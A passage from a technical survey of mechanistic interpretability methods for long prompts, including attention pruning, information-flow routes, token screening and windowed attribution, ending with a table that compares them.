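- On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the algorithm removed 97–99% of the links.
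- On texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens containing a hidden fact, it removed 90–96% of the links in Gemma 3 1B.

The linear memory growth depends on k staying the same as prompts get longer. If the lowest removal rates come from the shortest prompts, the number of links remaining in the reasoning traces grew about 3.7-fold while length grew 3.3-fold, which is close to linear. In the hidden-fact texts, the number of remaining links grew 160-fold while length grew 20-fold.

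Stream also doesn't keep positions fully separate. A link between two blocks stands for 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of tokens, so it can show which block contains a name but not which token in the block is the name. Rosser and colleagues report that the results take 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than full attention patterns. Storing links between blocks instead of tokens accounts for a factor of 1,024, and pruning accounts for the remaining factor of about 27 to 66. Smaller blocks would restore the detail but use more memory.

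In one 1,000-token text, the model found the hidden fact with k = 6 but not with k = 3. Subtracting the smaller set of links from the larger one left two routes from the fact to the output. This shows that the extra links matter together, but it doesn't show which of them are necessary.

The algorithm also removes a larger share of links at later tokens, because every block keeps links to the same number of earlier blocks, however many precede it. In texts longer than 8,000 tokens, this made the model miss facts placed near the end. Rosser and colleagues say that they make no causal claims for Stream and that it leaves out MLP layers and the residual stream. Stream could supply a list of cross-position edges for a circuit search to test, but the search would still have to handle the 13 billion edges within positions.

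### Using whole layers as nodes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, reduce both terms of the edge count. Their nodes are the states of the residual stream at each token, one after the attention block and one after the MLP in every layer. An attention edge combines all the heads in a layer, and each MLP is a single edge. A model with L layers then has:

edges = 2L·n + L·n(n + 1)/2

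For the fourteen-token sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, this gives 1,596 edges instead of 500,234. The edge count still includes a term that grows with the square of the sequence length, but for a model with the shape of Llama-3-8B, each pair of tokens contributes 32 edges instead of 3,072.

The search also avoids most of this smaller graph by working backwards:

1. Start from the final token's state in the last layer.
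2. Calculate what share of that state comes from each of its direct inputs.
3. Keep the inputs whose share is above a threshold τ.
4. Repeat from each state that the search has reached, and ignore the rest.

If neither the final "to" nor any other state on the route receives anything important from "store" in any layer, the search never examines the inputs to "store".

An input z receives a share of the state y in proportion to its closeness to y:

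closeness = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

The bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, if y is (4, 0) and its inputs are (3, 0) and (1, 0), their closeness scores are 3 and 1, so their shares are 75% and 25%. Since the shares sum to one, fewer than 25 inputs can exceed a threshold of 0.04, however long the prompt is, so the circuit grows at most linearly with prompt length.

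The same threshold is also a problem on long prompts. If half of a state comes equally from 1,000 tokens, each has a share of 0.0005 and the search drops them all. The search also drops inputs that oppose the total. If the two inputs were (5, 0) and (−1, 0), the sum would again be (4, 0), but the second input would get a share of zero even though removing it would change the state by a quarter.

Ferrando and Voita report that the method took 5 seconds on IOI, versus 8 minutes for ACDC on a batch of 50 examples. It needs one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt, which would make it easier to use on transcripts that don't have one. They calculate each head's share before combining them, so they could also check which heads the routes use. The routes included most of the heads from the hand-built IOI circuit, along with others that are active on almost any text. Comparing these routes with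 the routes for prompts without a repeated name removed the general-purpose heads. This is evidence that the method finds relevant heads, but overlap with a known circuit doesn't measure faithfulness.

Using whole states also loses detail. At the second "John", the residual stream contains both the name and the fact that it is repeated. A route through that state doesn't show which of the two the model used.

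*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses one node per token and layer. It examines how Llama-3-8B answers questions using retrieved documents, based on 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections than those for incorrect answers, and depended less on a single node.

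Their graphs are easier to store and compare than feature graphs, but take no less computation to produce, because they calculate the influence between individual features and then add it up by token. The graphs may also not be much smaller. With 32 layers and the hundred active features per token that Ameisen and colleagues report for their own transcoder, merging features into layers reduces the number of possible edges only about tenfold. Differences between the graphs for right and wrong answers suggest that the coarse graphs retain useful information, but they don't show that a particular path caused an answer.

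### Choosing which tokens to search

Another option is to score all the tokens with a method that takes little compute, such as the saliency scores Haklay and colleagues used to guide their schemas, and search only the most important tokens. If a researcher picks 200 tokens from an 8,192-token prompt, the graph has about 380 million edges, roughly 300 times fewer than before. The model still processes the whole prompt, but the search treats the other tokens as fixed.

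Scoring tokens one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Suppose the same file path appears in two messages of an agent transcript. The agent uses the right path 90% of the time if at least one copy is present, but only 10% of the time if neither is. Removing either copy alone has no effect, so both score zero and the search leaves out the only two places where the path appears.

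*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effect of removing several tokens as the sum of their separate effects plus a term for each pair. A score based on removing one token leaves out the pair terms. Recovering them by testing every pair in an 8,192-token prompt would take about 34 million tests, which is impractical.

Restoring one original token at a time in the counterfactual prompt would find the duplicated path, because either copy is enough. But this test misses tokens that work only together, such as the username and password an agent needs to log in. Removing either one from the original prompt would reveal that pair. Using both tests catches both simple cases, but not a transcript with two copies of the username and two of the password.

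A screen can also miss tokens where the model stores information from other tokens. The saliency mask that Haklay and colleagues print for one IOI prompt leaves out the token after the first mention of the giver, where the Previous Token Heads write the name. A search limited to the marked tokens would miss that path. Scoring activations in several layers, not just the input embeddings, might help find such tokens, because they can become important after the model writes information there.

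### Dividing the prompt into windows

A researcher can also divide a long prompt into overlapping windows and analyse each separately. Pramanik and colleagues tested this on inputs of 2,048 tokens, using windows of 512 tokens that overlap by half. Windowing cut the time to process 1,000 examples from 1,230 seconds to 690 and lowered the quality score from 0.58 to 0.54. The score measures how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls as the researchers delete the tokens ranked most important.

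This experiment concerns input attribution, not circuit discovery. HETA scores how much each input token contributes to an output token but doesn't identify the heads or MLPs involved. Pramanik and colleagues describe circuit discovery as outside their aims.

Adding an approximation of the pair effects that takes less compute reduced the time further, to 580 seconds, with a score of 0.55. A second set of results for the same input length gives 610 seconds and a score of 0.59, compared with 0.60 for the full method. The approximation therefore recovers some of the lost quality, but how much is unclear.

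A circuit search that used the same windows would lose more than these scores suggest. Tokens up to 256 positions apart always share a window, but tokens 512 or more positions apart never do. At 8,192 tokens, the windows would cover only 9% of token pairs. An instruction at the beginning of a transcript would have no direct edge to a tool call at the end, even if the model attended to it strongly. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that windows can miss rare long-distance interactions. An average score over many examples may barely change when one is missed, even if it is the interaction a researcher wants to explain.

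### Comparing the methods

Researchers use the longest inputs to test attention patterns and retrieval accuracy. They use much shorter prompts for the strongest tests of circuits, in which they ablate parts of the model.

| Method | What it thins | Longest input tested | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse post-training (Draye and colleagues) | Attention links | 8,192 tokens for retrieval accuracy; far shorter prompts for circuits | Circuits preserve 90% of the logit difference in the altered model |
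| Stream (Rosser and colleagues) | Attention links, in blocks of 32 tokens | 20,000 tokens | The model generates the same two tokens |
| Information flow routes (Ferrando and Voita) | Components, and states the search doesn't reach | Single sentences | Overlap with hand-built circuits |
| Layer-by-token graphs (Guo and colleagues) | Features, merged after scoring | Questions with several retrieved passages | Graphs differ between correct and incorrect answers |
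| Screening | Tokens that get a full search | No test of the complete procedure in these studies | None from these studies |
| Windows (Pramanik and colleagues) | Links between distant tokens | 2,048 tokens | Deletion score of 0.54, against 0.58 without windows; input attribution only |
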